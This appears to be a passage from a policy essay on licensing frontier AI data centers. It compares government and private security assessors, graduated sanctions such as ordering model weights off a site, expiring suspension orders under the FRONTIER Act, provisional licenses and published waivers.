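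Some in the AI industry support outside checks. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has endorsed the plan. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes its members using outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves much to the developer's discretion. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. A weak certificate could do that by giving an operator a defense after a theft without making the theft less likely.

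In September 2026, California passed laws creating a framework for independent verifiers and a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The registry must be fully running by January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*). A bill introduced on December 7 would go further and place outside auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that impose audits like these on developers.

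### Four ways to divide the work

A compute licensing system could divide assessment and decision-making in at least four ways. The operator could choose and pay an accredited firm, and the agency would accept the firm's certificate, as in CMMC. The agency could instead assign the firm and pay it from pooled fees, but still accept its certificate. Government inspectors could do everything. Or private assessors assigned by the agency could do most of the technical work, and an official would make the decision.

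| | Operator chooses the assessor | Agency assigns the assessor | Government inspectors | Private work, government decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Good, if the operator wants it | Good, if fees are high enough | Strong on foreign spies, weaker on AI hardware | Good, if officials can follow the work |
| Independence | Weak | Fairly strong | Strong toward operators, weak toward politicians | Fairly strong |
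| Speed | Fastest | Fast | Slow to expand | A few weeks slower |
| Secrecy | Operator limits who sees what | Assessors see rivals' secrets | Easiest for classified information | Most people see the findings |
| Legal authority | Open to challenge | Open to challenge | Strong | Strong |

Letting operators choose their own assessors is fastest because they can book one whenever they like. But for a site that takes two years to build, a more honest report is worth a few weeks' delay, as long as everyone can plan for it.

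It is harder to say whether secrecy favors government or private assessors. A government inspector with a clearance can compare what a site does with what intelligence agencies know about current attacks, which most private assessors cannot. But a government office that keeps detailed findings on every frontier facility is an attractive target. Private assessors create another risk, because one who inspects both Google and Microsoft learns both companies' secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the company's premises and splitting the work so that no auditor sees everything. The FRONTIER Act would let developers forbid compliance auditors to take notes, which would protect secrets but make the auditors' conclusions hard to recheck.

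The best of the four options is probably for private firms to assess the facility and the government to decide on the license, if the agency also chooses the assessors. The agency gets the help of specialists it could not easily hire, and because any refusal comes from a government official, it avoids the question of whether a private firm may close a business.

The Boeing case suggests that the success of this arrangement would depend on the official's staff. Suppose three government experts spend four weeks on each assessment, partly on site with the assessors. Forty assessments a year would take 480 person-weeks, or ten full-time people. Each facility would get 12 person-weeks of the experts' time, about as much as FedRAMP gave GCC High in three and a half years. The experts would choose a few of the most important claims, such as the list of machines that can read the weights, and examine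 each one until they understood it themselves, without having to repeat the whole assessment.

The agency would also need a few inspectors of its own for unannounced visits and break-in tests. If only private firms entered the buildings, officials would soon depend on those firms for everything they knew about the facilities.

The strongest alternative is a fully governmental team. A hundred people is a small agency, and DIBCAC shows that government cybersecurity assessors can be good at their work. If Congress let the agency pay what specialists earn in industry, there would be much less reason to use private firms. With both government staff and private firms, the agency could lose some of its staff to budget cuts or to an AI company without losing all its assessors at once. But officials may assume that the private assessors have checked something while the assessors assume that the officials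 will.

The official who decides whether to license a facility should not depend on its operator, no matter who does the assessment. The Justice Department judged Microsoft's GCC High while also being one of its customers, and the official who approved it later went to work for Microsoft. A licensing law could bar agencies that buy an operator's services from deciding on its license, and require officials to wait before taking a job with an operator. The New York bill would let the state impose a similar waiting period on auditors' employees.

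### Why closing a working site is so hard

Stargate Abilene's power capacity in November equaled that of about eight of the buildings running there in March. At the earlier estimate of $2.7 billion of equipment per building, the site would hold about $22 billion of equipment, which would lose more than $80 million in value each week it sat idle. The operator would also lose customers, and the developers who train models there would lose time to their competitors.

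An official who orders a shutdown causes all of that damage immediately and visibly. If the official does nothing, there may be no theft, or nobody may ever notice one. Most people would do nothing. According to a separate report by the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA let Southwest Airlines fly dozens of aircraft for several years without knowing whether they were airworthy, even though nobody needed those aircraft as much as some AI companies need their largest site.

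An agency that can only punish operators by closing their facilities will therefore rarely do so, and operators will know that. It needs smaller sanctions that officials would be willing to impose routinely.

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act, also generally requires an agency to give a licensee written notice and a chance to comply before starting proceedings to suspend its license. The agency can skip this step if the violation was willful, or if public health, interest or safety requires it.

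### Taking away the weights before the power

A frontier data center can keep running without its most valuable model, whereas a nuclear plant cannot operate without its fuel. This makes the data center easier to regulate. If assessors find a way for a thief to reach the weights, the agency can order the operator to remove them but let it use the chips for other work, such as running older models or serving scientific customers. Most of the equipment keeps earning money while the operator repairs the weakness.

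| What the assessors find | What the agency does | What the operator can still run |
|---|---|---|
| A gap that gives no route to the weights | Sets a repair deadline | Everything |
| A missed deadline | Adds a daily fine and bars new buildings from connecting | Everything already running |
| A route to the weights | Orders the most valuable weights off the site | Less sensitive work |
| An intruder in the systems, or a deliberate lie about security | Suspends the affected systems or the whole license | Repairs and a safe shutdown |

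If the agency orders a developer to remove a model's weights, the developer needs room at another licensed site, and the move creates an opportunity to steal them. If the weakness is in a login system that all the company's sites share, there may be nowhere safer to move them. The agency would then have to choose between a suspension and temporary protections, such as cutting the cluster off from outside networks. During a training run, the order would also stop the run, so developers would oppose it almost as strongly as a closure.

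Whether a daily fine leads to a quick repair depends on its size. Suppose a repair would idle two buildings for three weeks and cost the operator $60 million now, but almost nothing once a training run ends in 40 days. If the fine is $1 million a day, the operator saves $20 million by paying it and waiting. At $2 million a day, it would do better to stop and repair immediately. An agency that wants a quick repair therefore has to set the fine above what the delay is worth to the operator, and a fixed maximum in the law may not allow that.

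### Suspension orders that expire

When a suspension is necessary, the emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act are a useful model. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict all or part of the work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The steps are these:

1. The Secretary notifies the developer and gives it a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
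2. A provisional order takes effect and lasts up to 45 days.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days, and the government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. A final order lasts 90 days. To renew it, the Secretary must make a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Each order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted. Commerce would publish final orders with the sensitive parts removed, and a court could overturn one that was arbitrary or unlawful.

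Expiry dates make it easier for an official to act, because a mistaken decision lapses on its own. They also require the agency to keep proving its case while the operator's lawyers look for errors. For a security weakness, the evidence should be simple, because it only has to show whether the operator has closed the route to the model weights.

The Act's maximum fine for ignoring an order is $10 million a day. A site the size of Abilene would lose more than that in equipment value alone by obeying, so the fine is not enough by itself. The threats of a court injunction and of up to ten years in prison for willful violations would probably do more to make operators comply.

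A compute license could not simply borrow these powers. The bill allows these orders only when there is an imminent risk of mass death or enormous damage, which a security lapse such as a propped-open door at a data center will rarely create. The bill also makes these orders the only way for the government to restrict a model on the ground of such a risk, unless another law expressly refers to that section. If Congress passed the bill and a licensing law without connecting them, an operator could argue that its license suspension was an illegal emergency order.

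### Provisional licenses and repair deadlines

Refusing a license does the least damage before a building opens. If the agency licenses each building at a site separately, a refusal delays one building instead of closing eight.

Sites that are already running when the law takes effect need a different route. The agency could give each one a provisional license after a short check for the worst weaknesses, with a full assessment due by a fixed date. A provisional license can easily become permanent, because under the Administrative Procedure Act a license for a continuing activity does not expire while the agency is considering a proper and timely application for a new one. An operator could apply on the last day and keep running for as long as the agency took to decide. To prevent this, Congress would have to write an exception or make the agency restrict what the site may hold once the assessment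 deadline passes.

Repair deadlines should depend on what a weakness exposes. CMMC gives companies 180 days to fix minor gaps, which is generous but tolerable for a missing document. A weakness that could let an attacker reach the model weights needs a temporary fix within hours or days, even if the permanent one requires new equipment and takes months. The operator should have to propose both fixes, and the weights should stay on site only if an assessor confirms the temporary one.

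### Waivers that somebody has to sign

Some operators will be unable to meet a requirement on time for good reasons. A supplier may deliver late, or the requirement may not make sense for a new kind of chip. If the law has no waivers, officials will pretend that such sites comply. FedRAMP's approval of GCC High was close to a waiver, since it came with a warning to agencies about unknown risks.

Publishing waivers makes it harder to grant them too freely, which GAO worried the Pentagon might do under CMMC. The public notice could name the operator, the official who signed, the general subject, the reason and the expiry date, but it should leave out details that would help someone break in. A confidential version for the assessors and the relevant committees of Congress would describe the weakness and the temporary protections. The agency could publish more once the operator had fixed the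 weakness.

The agency should also publish the total number of waivers, so that anyone can see if it loosens the standard without changing the text. Forty sites with 110 requirements each have 4,400 requirements to meet in all. If the number of waivers rose from 44 to 440 over two years, the share of requirements waived would rise from 1% to 10%.

A waiver for a site that holds a frontier model should last a few months at most. A more senior official should have to sign any renewal, which would make it harder for that official to claim later that they weren't consulted.
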